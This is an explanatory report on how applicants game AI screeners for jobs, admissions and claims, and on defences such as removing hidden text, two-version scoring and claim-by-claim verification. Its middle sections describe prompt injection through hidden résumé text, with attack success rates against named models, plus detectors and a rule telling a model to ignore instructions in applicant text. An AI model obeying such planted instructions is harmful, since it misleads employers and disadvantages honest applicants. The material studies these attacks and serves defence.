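# Making AI Screening of Applicants Robust to Gaming

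## What AI screeners decide and how applicants try to influence them

An AI screener is a system that scores, questions, approves or rejects people who apply for something granted selectively, such as a job, a university place, a grant, a loan or an insurance payout. Some screeners decide alone, and others assess applications before a human makes the final decision. Many newer screeners use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to read an application and produce a score, a follow-up question or a decision. "Applicant" here means anyone being screened, including a shopper who wants a refund.

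Applicants adapt to screening. Most polish their applications, some exaggerate, and a few forge material. Gaming means changing what the screener sees to get a better decision, without improving the merit that the decision should reward.

### From application to decision

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The report's *Key findings* describe a hiring process that often starts with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. Software then scores and ranks CVs, runs psychometric tests or behaviour games, or scores transcripts of interview answers. Recruiters mostly meet applicants after these steps. One company in the report received about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate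 roles.

A human usually makes the final choice from a shortlist, at least officially, but the ICO concluded that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions at some stage, with no meaningful human involvement. It saw this problem most clearly in rejections. A manager who reads a shortlist never sees the applicants whom the score removed, and they can be the majority. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported in November that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications.

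Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary widely. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* put use in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human-resources employees. In the same poll, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects some applicants before any human looks at them. MyPerfectResume sells résumé tools and polled people already involved in hiring, so SHRM's lower figure is the better guide to employers in general. But large employers receive a disproportionate share of applications, so an applicant's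 chance of being screened by AI is probably well above 27%.

Universities have also begun using AI to screen applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions offices across the United States turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. Virginia Tech (2025), which had 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, announced that it would pair human essay readers with an AI model. At Caltech, an AI-assisted tool called VIVA helped screen roughly 10% of recent early applicants, according to a Los Angeles Times article on Magzter. Colleges insist that the software only informs a human decision. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill rewrote its admissions page to make that point after a student newspaper's report on its essay software drew many complaints (Fortune, 2025).

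Insurers and retailers can run similar steps on a claim form, photographs and receipts, but their systems pay routine claims quickly and send unusual ones to a human. Public funders typically check eligibility first, then score proposals, then pass the best to a panel. An AI screener can work at any of these stages.

### What applicants change

A claim is one checkable statement in an application, such as a degree, a skill or a date. Applicants can change their claims and nearly everything else in the application.

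| What the applicant changes | Example | What is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An LLM rewrites a résumé around the phrases in the job advert | Often no fact at all, only the impression of fit or effort |
| Text hidden from human readers | White letters on a white page carry keywords or an instruction to the AI | The screener scores a different page from the one a person sees |
| Bare claims | The applicant lists a skill they lack | The statement itself |
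| Documents | A forged certificate, an edited payslip, a generated photograph of damage | The proof of the statement |
| Outside sources | A friend poses as a former manager; an invented employer has a web page | The independence of the proof |
| Identity | One person sits the interview under another's name | Whose record it is |

These tactics appear together. Andrew Losowsky, who was hiring an engineer for the news organisations The Markup and CalMatters, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Losowsky (2026) reports in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* that many applicants gave near-identical four-sentence answers assembled from the advert and the "About" page. Several résumés listed work at ordinary employers that matched the advert almost perfectly, including a trucking company where the applicant had supposedly built data dashboards with journalists. Several applicants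 named an employer whose web address did not work.

The identity case came closest to succeeding. One résumé listed a company where Losowsky knew someone, and that contact confirmed the employment and recommended the person highly. On the video call, the applicant, who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, said it was freezing there that day, but the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky sent the contact a screenshot, and the contact replied that this was not the person the company had hired, which meant the job history and reference were real but belonged to someone else.

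It is harder to establish how often applicants use each tactic than to show that they use it. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) lists invented skills and hidden text among the ways applicants try to get past automated screening. The hiring-software company Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and more than half of the employers surveyed had added an extra human interview.

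### Where honest presentation ends

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the decision without changing the true quality that the decision is meant to predict, while improvement changes both. Adding "Python" to a résumé is gaming if the applicant cannot program, and learning Python is improvement. Some actions are partly both, such as taking a short course that teaches something and also looks impressive on a résumé. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies such cases, where a scoring rule can prompt cosmetic changes and real improvement at once.

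Deception is narrower than gaming, because it requires something untrue. An applicant who pays a career adviser to rearrange a truthful résumé may be gaming the score, but few people would call that dishonest. What counts as gaming also depends on the job, since writing well is part of a copywriter's work but matters little to a welder's. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the two labels often carry a moral judgement, with gaming as the bad one, and cites an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them.

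People disagree most about using AI to write the application. When the test-preparation company Kaplan surveyed 220 admissions officers at top US colleges in mid-2025, 2% said applicants could use generative AI for essays, 30% banned it, and 68% had no policy (Shimabukuro, 2026). Opponents argue that an essay should show how the applicant thinks. Caltech, in its *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy*, tells applicants that it hears their voice in their essays. Applicants can answer that employers use AI too. In a survey reported in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026), 87% of employers used AI in hiring, and 82% were wary of applicants who used it. In a YouGov poll covered by TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter job applications.

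Losowsky allowed AI help with writing but objected to the invented experience. Shimabukuro quotes a similar test proposed by the University of Pennsylvania: applicants should not submit text if they could not explain in conversation how they arrived at it. This rule is more workable than a ban because an interviewer can apply it, while software for detecting AI-written text remains unreliable.

### How a scoring rule changes what it scores

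A designer can predict some of the ways applicants will respond to a screener. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) sets out the standard version as a game between "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury moves first and chooses a decision rule *f*. Contestant has a true input *x* but may submit a different input *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)*. Contestant chooses the *y* that maximizes *f(y) − c(x, y)*, where *f(y)* is the value of the decision that *y* brings. Jury wants a rule whose decisions still match what *x* deserves when Contestant submits that *y*.

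Suppose, for example, that people with an honest score of 70 or more deserve a place, and that a place is worth exactly the effort of faking 15 points. If the bar is at 70, everyone between 55 and 70 has reason to fake their way over it, and Jury accepts many people it should turn down. If Jury foresees this and moves the bar to 85, only people with an honest score of at least 70 have reason to fake, so the right group gets in. But everyone between 70 and 85 must now inflate their score to win a place they already deserved, and an applicant at 75 who refuses is rejected.

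The higher bar works only because faking takes effort or money. If a tool lets anyone reach any score with neither, people at 45 clear every bar as easily as people at 75, and moving the bar can't separate them. Even when faking does take effort or money, a good rule can be very hard to calculate. The 2015 paper proves that for general cost functions, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case.

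Actual applicants rarely know the rule. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, point out that LLM editing is so cheap that people do it without knowing whether it will help. They tested the effect with 50 résumés from the right occupation (qualified) and 50 from others (unqualified), using an open-source résumé scorer and telling the LLM to add no facts. For a product-manager job, editing by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified résumés' scores until their distribution was indistinguishable from that of the unedited qualified résumés. Cheaper models helped much less. Applicants now have better models than any of those tested.

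### Why polished text has lost value as evidence

Employers used to learn something about applicants from a tailored letter because it took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal requiring effort is informative when able people can produce it more easily than others. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an LLM to grade how closely proposals fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long workers had spent on them.

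Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal with a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. In the period from late March 2024, the equivalent cut was $14.85. The average number of applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7. Before LLMs, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and among hired workers, better tailoring predicted a completed job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion. In proposals written with the site's own AI tool, more time was associated with a lower tailoring score. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal.

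The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before LLMs, then removed all written signals, so that employers in the model could judge workers only by their bids and visible characteristics such as reputation. Workers in the top fifth of ability won jobs 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. Abler workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they win fewer jobs when employers rely more on price, and visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. These estimates describe an extreme case, since employers in the real market still placed some value on tailoring in 2024. The study did not observe this shift in actual hires.

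In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same site's launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023, using over 5 million cover letters. They measured tailoring by the overlap of important words between letter and job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped weaker writers most. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with the applicant) fell by 52%, with a drop of about 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters also lost some of the benefit.

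That 52% comes from a before-and-after comparison in months when GPT-4 was also spreading, so it is safer to attribute the change to AI writing tools in general than to this one tool. Employers meanwhile gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This is some evidence against a sharp early drop in the quality of hires, though their data end five months after the launch. Both studies concern small freelance jobs on a single platform, and university essays may have lost a larger or smaller share of their value.

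AI can leave strong applicants worse off even when employers can still identify them. In the theoretical model in Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, strong applicants must write better to stand out when imitation is easier, and the extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves. The model's alternative is evidence for which AI is a poorer substitute, such as a supervised work trial.

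### Two kinds of error, and a worked case

A screener that no longer trusts polished text can still make two kinds of error. It can approve an applicant based on an untrue claim (a false acceptance) or turn down an applicant whose relevant claims are true (a false rejection). More suspicion reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted to having turned away real people they took for AI. The 90% is a share of recruiters rather than applications, but it suggests that the mistake is common.

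False rejections also happen when no applicant is gaming the screener. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested models on résumés that had the same qualifications and differed only in presentation. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that judged competence best, still reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. These are small open models, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

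In a hypothetical case, an employer has 20 jobs and 1,000 applicants. All the applicants claim a skill the jobs require, but 200 of them lack it. If the employer believes every claim and the false claimants otherwise look as strong as the rest, about 4 of the 20 hires will lack the skill. If gaming makes each false claimant twice as likely to be hired as a truthful applicant, the number rises to nearly 7.

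With 20 jobs and 800 truthful applicants, at least 780 of those applicants will go without a job however good the screening is. This case therefore counts a truthful applicant's rejection as false only if it happened because the screener doubted or misread a true claim. Truthful applicants outnumber those making false claims, which matters for any check the employer adds. Each percentage point of false claims that the check misses leaves 2 unqualified people in the running, while each percentage point of true claims that it wrongly doubts removes 8 qualified people.

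## Removing hidden text and discounting tailored wording

An AI screener should read the same application that a person would read, so the employer should remove hidden text before scoring. Résumés usually arrive as PDFs, which can contain text that doesn't show on the page, and software that extracts the text for an LLM picks up those words too. Deleting them removes nothing a human reader would have seen. Visible wording that an applicant has tailored with an LLM has to stay, so the employer can only reduce its influence on the score.

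### What applicants hide, and how often

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting text in a document to steer an LLM that reads it. The text an applicant hides can be an instruction to approve or praise the applicant, or it can be data, such as a list of skills, an invented job or a copy of the advert's requirements. An instruction works only if an LLM reads and follows it, but a hidden skill list can also raise the score in older software that counts keywords.

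*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. The rate was 1.19% among the 83,277 résumés from a tool that matches applicants to jobs, which dated from July 2024 to November 2025. It was 0.91% among the 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems, which went back to July 2019. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only data, most often skills. Applicants who wrote instructions used ordinary readable sentences, not the machine-optimised strings that academic attacks often rely on.

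In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching tool's rate also fell, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. The paper's abstract mentions only an increase, which matches the 2024 figures but not the latest ones. The number of affected résumés in the matching tool still grew, because applications increased faster than the rate fell. Hidden instructions made up 9.5% of cases in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one, so their share may be growing.

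Companies' own counts vary more. Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed over six months, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of those it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur. Greenhouse saw higher rates for tech, crypto and cybersecurity jobs, The Independent reported. Surveys produce far larger numbers. Fortune (2025) cites a Greenhouse report in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text. That figure is a poor guide to how many résumés contain hidden text, because it includes anyone who has ever used it, and some respondents may have had ordinary keyword-matching in mind.

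### Two ways to detect it

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. In the first, a program checks the PDF for text that is tiny, close in colour to the background, or invisible when the page is drawn. About 2% of résumés fail one of these checks. An LLM then reads only the suspicious passages and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate the screening or a harmless accident. The detector flags the résumé if the LLM judges any passage to be manipulative.

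The second detector turns every page of the document into an image, as a person would see it, and separately extracts all the text. A model that can read images then looks for extracted text that isn't visible on the page and judges whether someone hid it on purpose.

Both detectors used GPT-5 and gave valid results for 62,029 résumés. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text found |
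|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Visual rules and LLM only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, Zhang and colleagues estimate each detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged résumés that contained deliberately hidden text. They estimate 86.1% for the visual rules with an LLM and 92.7% for the page comparison. The rules' false alarms were mostly decorative text, odd headers and watermark fragments left by conversion software. The page comparison sometimes reported visible text as missing.

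Recall, the share of all affected résumés that a detector catches, is harder to measure. The paper gives no exact figure, because someone would have to read all 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. Of the roughly 724 genuine cases that at least one detector found, the rules caught about 94% and the page comparison about 77%. These figures are upper limits on recall, since both detectors may have missed the same résumés. A sample of 100 unflagged résumés contained no missed cases, but a sample that small is still consistent with up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés, or some 1,800, being affected. The 1% prevalence figure also includes false alarms, and without them it falls to about 0.9%. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or well above it.

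General-purpose detectors did much worse on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught 7% of the 100 and PromptGuard 5%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text. These tools look for suspicious wording, but a hidden list of programming languages differs from an ordinary one only in that people can't see it.

The rules cost about $0.0001 per résumé and the page comparison $0.0134, or roughly $1 and $134 for 10,000 applications. Running the rules on every résumé and the comparison only on those the rules flag would be sensible, since every reviewed case on which both agreed was genuine.

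### How far hidden text moves a decision

Zhang and colleagues had no hiring outcomes, so they could not tell whether the hidden text worked. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, and added one sentence to a résumé that either praised the applicant or told the model to rank that person first. The models received plain text, so the experiment only measures the effect of the words once they reach the model.

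When all ten applicants had five years' experience and only one used the trick, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up by just over 4 places on average with either sentence. The maximum average gain among ten equal applicants is 4.5 places, so the trick came close to guaranteeing first place. GPT-4o-mini moved the applicant up by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an order. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it nearly disappeared once about 80% of them used it.

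Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when applicants are alike and few manipulate. Their results for mixed pools support the claim about similarity for praise but not for orders. In a pool of five applicants with ten years' experience and five with five years', an order lifted a less experienced applicant by 6.5 places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 under GPT-4o-mini, more than in the pool of equals. Less experienced applicants start lower and have more room to rise, but 6.5 places is enough to take someone from eighth to first or second. The conclusion that manipulation works best when it is rare is more worrying, because at a prevalence of around 1% most real manipulators face little competition from others.

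Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more models and more kinds of hidden text. The models sorted 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job adverts into "no match", "potential match" and "strong match". An attack counted as successful if it raised a pair's category. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models with no defence in place.

| Model | Hidden keywords | Hidden instruction | Invented experience | False change to the job's requirements |
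|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Hidden keywords, the kind that real applicants use most, changed few decisions except in the two minimal-reasoning settings. They may have more effect in systems that sort a résumé into fields and match keywords before an LLM sees it, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is one reason they are popular. Newer models were not always safer, and letting GPT-5 mini reason at length helped greatly. Almost any added text could change decisions in the minimal-reasoning settings, so an employer should test for this before turning reasoning down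 to save money.

Some of these upgrades went to applicants whom human reviewers would reject. Three annotators judged 61 of the pairs and unanimously rejected 19. Hidden text raised the pass rate for those 19 from 5.3% to 42.2%, averaged across models and attacks.

Neither experiment includes a model released in 2026. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found that text invisible on the page still reached newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The strongest defence was reading each page as an image, if a service did so for documents of every length. The newest models may or may not act on hidden text when scoring applicants, but an employer can avoid the risk by keeping the text out.

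### Deleting the text rather than training the model to resist it

Defences that leave the hidden text in place can make a model reject more honest applicants. Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, which cut successful attacks by 10.1 percentage points. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions cut them by 15.4 points, and doing both cut them by 26.3. But the share of untampered applications that passed also fell, from 46.2% to 33.7% with the warning, 35.9% with the training and 26.8% with both. The combined defence therefore turned away about two in five of the untampered applications that would otherwise have passed.

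Reading only the visible page avoids most of this harm, because an honest résumé should look the same before and after cleaning. Barach (2026) recommends this in *ResumeShield*, along with treating concealment itself as the warning sign, whatever the hidden words are. Barach also puts the applicant's text in a marked block and tells the model never to follow instructions inside it. The block stopped every attack in the paper's benchmark, but the screener was a simulation programmed to ignore instructions in the block. Barach acknowledges that a real model would not always ignore them.

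A flag should lead to a human review, not a rejection. About one in seven of the résumés flagged by Zhang and colleagues' visual rules was flagged by mistake, and an applicant may not know that a downloaded template contains hidden text. The screener can score the visible page as usual and show the reviewer the hidden passage. If an applicant moves a hidden skill list into plain view, it becomes an ordinary claim, which removing hidden text does not verify.

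### Wording that everyone can see

Tailored text has lost much of its value as evidence, but LLM screeners still respond to it. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Compared with the average for the same candidate, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points higher, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that applicants can run free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points lower.

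The differences shrank when the screeners also saw the CV, with the largest advantage falling to 0.12 points, but they could still affect who got a place. In the worst pairing, where strong candidates used a poorly rated writing model and weaker ones used a well-rated one, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost a place because of the mismatch.

Some models also prefer their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, compared résumés written by LLMs with equivalent ones written by people. According to Pagan and colleagues, the LLMs favoured their own versions 67–82% of the time, and applicants who used the screener's model gained a 23–60% advantage in shortlisting. They themselves found smaller effects with newer models, at most 0.22 points when the CV was present and essentially none for Claude Haiku 4.5. In Chen and Xiao's tests of small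 screeners, AI-polished prose reversed 40% of Qwen2.5-7B's paired decisions, and layout changes reversed 47%.

The simplest remedy is to give the cover letter less weight than the CV, or to drop it. Applicants can still tailor the wording of the CV.

### Scoring two versions of every résumé

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cohen and colleagues propose a two-ticket scheme that gives every applicant the benefit of a good rewrite. The employer runs each submitted résumé through its own LLM, scores both versions, and passes the applicant if either one scores high enough. The scheme relies on the finding that a second LLM edit changed a résumé much less than the first, so people who had already used a strong model had little more to gain. The employer keeps the submitted version because a rewrite sometimes lowers the score.

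The mathematical model behind the scheme divides a résumé into style and facts, such as skills and years of experience. An LLM keeps the facts and replaces the style with a random draw, whose quality depends on the LLM and not on the original writing. Two groups of applicants have equally good résumés, but one group has a better LLM. Editing costs nothing, and applicants submit whichever version would score higher. The employer cannot see who used which LLM. It scores résumés with a fixed program and sets the passing score to accept as many qualified applicants as it can without accepting any unqualified ones.

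Take a qualified applicant whose own draft falls just short. Let *a* be the chance that the applicant's LLM lifts the résumé over the bar, and *h* the chance that the employer's LLM does. The applicant fails only if both rewrites fail, so the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

Suppose *a* is 60% for an applicant with a strong LLM and 20% for one with a weak LLM. Those are their chances under ordinary screening, a gap of 40 points. If *h* is 50%, the two-ticket scheme raises their chances to 80% and 60%, halving the gap to 20 points. An applicant with no LLM goes from 0% to 50%.

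Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. As long as the bar stays the same, the gap between the groups cannot widen, and qualified people in both groups are at least as likely to pass as before. The employer can certainly keep the same bar if its LLM is no better than the best one applicants use. A better LLM might lift unqualified résumés over the old bar and force the employer to raise it.

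The employer can also repeat the rewrite, giving each applicant *n* tries instead of two. With five employer rewrites, the applicants in the example have chances of 98.75% and 97.5%, only 1.25 points apart. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, until the outcome depends only on the original résumé and the employer's LLM. The proof requires the employer's LLM to be at least as good as the applicants' best, while keeping the bar in place requires it to be no better. Only an LLM of exactly equal strength meets both conditions, and an employer that doesn't know which LLMs applicants use can't be sure of having one.

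The test used 520 real résumés from technology workers, half from project managers and half from interface designers. "Qualified" again meant having the right occupation. The employer and the advantaged half of the applicants used GPT-4o, while the other half had a weaker tool or none.

| Job | Other group's tool | Qualified applicants accepted, before → after | Gap between groups, before → after |
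|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 points |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 points |

The scheme helped most where access to tools was most unequal, and made little difference once the other group had GPT-4o mini, which was free when the researchers ran the test. Even in the best case, 62% of qualified applicants failed, because the researchers set the bar high enough to keep out nearly all unqualified people. The scoring program measured word similarity between résumé and advert, so an LLM screener might respond differently, although a rewrite by the screener's own model could plausibly cancel some of its bias toward its own style.

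When an LLM rewrites an applicant's text, it can add qualifications the applicant never mentioned. Cohen and colleagues checked only a sample of their rewrites for such additions. An employer using the scheme should compare the facts in the original and the rewrite before scoring either.

The scheme evens out wording but does not check whether claims are true. The proofs assume that applicants do not change their facts. If someone adds a skill they lack, a faithful rewrite keeps it, so the false claim appears in both versions with equally good prose around it.

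## Splitting an application into claims and asking for proof

An AI screener can catch a false claim only if it looks at evidence beyond the applicant's own wording, such as a certificate, a former manager's reply or a piece of work. A designer can make the screener ask for this evidence by having it list the application's claims, each with a status and a note of what would prove it, instead of giving the whole application one score.

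### Building the claim table

The employer should list its criteria before the model reads any application, and keep them where hidden text can't override them. Hidden text often did so in Mu and colleagues' tests.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM hiring tools, follows this order. Its researchers had GPT-5.6 turn each job description into a standard list of required and preferred qualifications. They then wrote résumés in which specific passages support specific qualifications. For example, a line about writing SQL queries supports a requirement for SQL, a database language. Their minimum standard was that a résumé with every required qualification should reach the shortlist. They ran each of 210 résumés through four models 20 times, because a model's answers can vary between calls even with its randomness set to zero. A claim table from a single call may therefore miss something,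 and running the extraction several times costs little.

Next, the model splits the résumé into claims. "Led a team of five at Norwood Foods that cut delivery costs by 30%" contains at least four: the applicant worked at Norwood Foods, the applicant led a team of five there, delivery costs fell by 30%, and the team caused the fall. A payslip proves only the first. The model should quote the exact words each claim came from. An ordinary program can then check that those words appear in the résumé, which catches quotations the model made up.

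Every claim starts as unverified, however plausible it sounds. Part of the table for a hypothetical data analyst might look like this:

| Claim | Criterion | Status | What would count as proof | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right to work | Required | Verified | Official check, already done | None |
| Wrote SQL queries for three years at a logistics firm | Required: SQL | Unverified | The firm confirms the role and dates; the applicant completes a short supervised task | Request evidence |
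| Has a statistics degree, 2021 | Required: degree | Unverified | The university confirms the award | Request consent to check |
| Speaks fluent Spanish | Preferred | Unverified | Test certificate or a short call | Ask only if it could decide the outcome |
| Cut reporting time by 40% | None | Unverified | Not needed | Give no credit |

The employer should fill in the proof column before it sees what the applicant sends. Otherwise an impressive document can pass even if it doesn't prove the claim. The SQL row lists two kinds of proof because a confirmed job title doesn't show that the person can write a query.

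### When to request evidence

A screener that can only approve or reject has to guess whether an unverified claim is true. A third outcome, "request evidence", lets it postpone the decision. But requesting evidence for every claim creates too much paperwork for both sides, so the screener needs a rule for choosing which claims to ask about.

One workable rule is to score each application twice, first counting every unverified claim as true and then counting every one as false. The screener can reject applicants who fail on the first score, since no proof would help them, and approve those who pass on the second. It requests evidence only from applicants who pass on the first score but fail on the second.

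Suppose the passing score is 70, and an applicant scores 78 with all claims accepted and 61 without the unverified ones. If the unverified claims are worth 12, 3 and 2 points, the screener should ask for proof of only the first, because proving it is enough to pass and proving the other two is not. The screener should also test the effect of removing claims together. If the same 17 points came from four claims worth 5, 4, 4 and 4, each would look unimportant on its own because the applicant would still pass without it, but the applicant would fail without all four.

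When places are limited, the employer doesn't know the bar until it has seen the other applications. It can estimate the bar from earlier rounds, or rank everyone provisionally and ask only those near the top for proof.

It is best to ask for proof of claims that could change the decision, are in real doubt, and are easy to prove. If the employer can look up a professional licence in a public register, it has no reason to ask the applicant for a copy. Providing proof also takes the applicant's time and money. An old certificate may take five minutes to find, but a letter from a company that closed in 2019 may be impossible to get. Asking for proof of a few extra claims, chosen at random, makes it harder for applicants to learn which claims are safe to inflate.

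Cheap proof is worth requesting only if it is much harder to produce when the claim is false.

### How much a certificate should change belief

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

To update a belief, the screener multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. Suppose 80% of the people who claim a skill have it, so the odds are 4 to 1. If 95% of truthful claimants and 5% of untruthful ones can produce a certificate, the ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. A certificate then raises the odds to 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. Among 1,000 claimants, 760 of the 800 who have the skill send a certificate, as do 10 of the 200 who lack it, so 760 of the 770 certificates come from truthful people.

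Now suppose forgery becomes easy and 60% of untruthful claimants can produce a certificate. The employer then receives 760 certificates from truthful claimants and 120 from untruthful ones. The ratio falls to 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.58, and a certificate raises the probability that the claim is true to only 86.4%.

| Untruthful claimants who can produce a certificate | Likelihood ratio | Belief if a certificate arrives | Belief if none arrives |
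|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 98.7% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 86.4% | 33.3% |

Easy forgery also makes a missing certificate weaker evidence that a claim is false. In both cases 40 truthful people can't produce one, but when forgery is easy, most of the untruthful people can, so a third of those who send nothing are telling the truth. The screener should offer everyone who sends nothing another way to prove the claim before rejecting them.

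The same arithmetic applies to the employer with 20 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom lack a required skill. Suppose it asks only 60 finalists for a certificate, and false claimants are as likely as anyone else to be finalists. About 12 of the 60 will lack the skill. If the employer hires at random from those who send a certificate, about 0.3 of the 20 hires will lack the skill when certificates are hard to forge and 2.7 when they are easy to forge, compared with 4 without any check. Detecting forgeries helps by reducing the share of false claimants whose certificates pass.

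The ratio is much lower for polished writing. If 80% of truthful claimants and 75% of untruthful ones send a well-tailored letter, receiving one raises the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 81%.

An employer can multiply the ratios of two documents only if the documents are independent evidence. A reference letter adds almost nothing to a certificate if anyone who forges one also forges the other. An organiser's own results page adds more, because the applicant would have to alter someone else's website to fake it.

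### How Caltech checks its applicants

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) already asks undergraduate applicants for proof of particular claims. The rule in its *Verification of Submitted Materials* is "If you submit it, we will verify it." Applicants affirm that everything they submit is complete and true, then upload proof of any supplementary material through its online portal, the Beaver Breakroom.

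Caltech lists what it accepts for each kind of claim. For a science fair, applicants can send a certificate or a public link to the project or results. For a summer programme, it recommends proof directly from the programme, such as an administrator's email or an official list of participants. It generally prefers links, which makes sense because applicants can easily edit a certificate.

Caltech asks applicants who submit research for the paper where possible, a form describing their role and how they got the opportunity, and a letter about their specific contribution from someone who knows the work (*Research Papers and Publications*). Caltech emails the recommender a link for uploading the letter, so it doesn't have to go through the applicant. But the applicant supplies the email address, and could use it to set up a false recommender. About 42% of the students Caltech recently admitted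 had submitted research.

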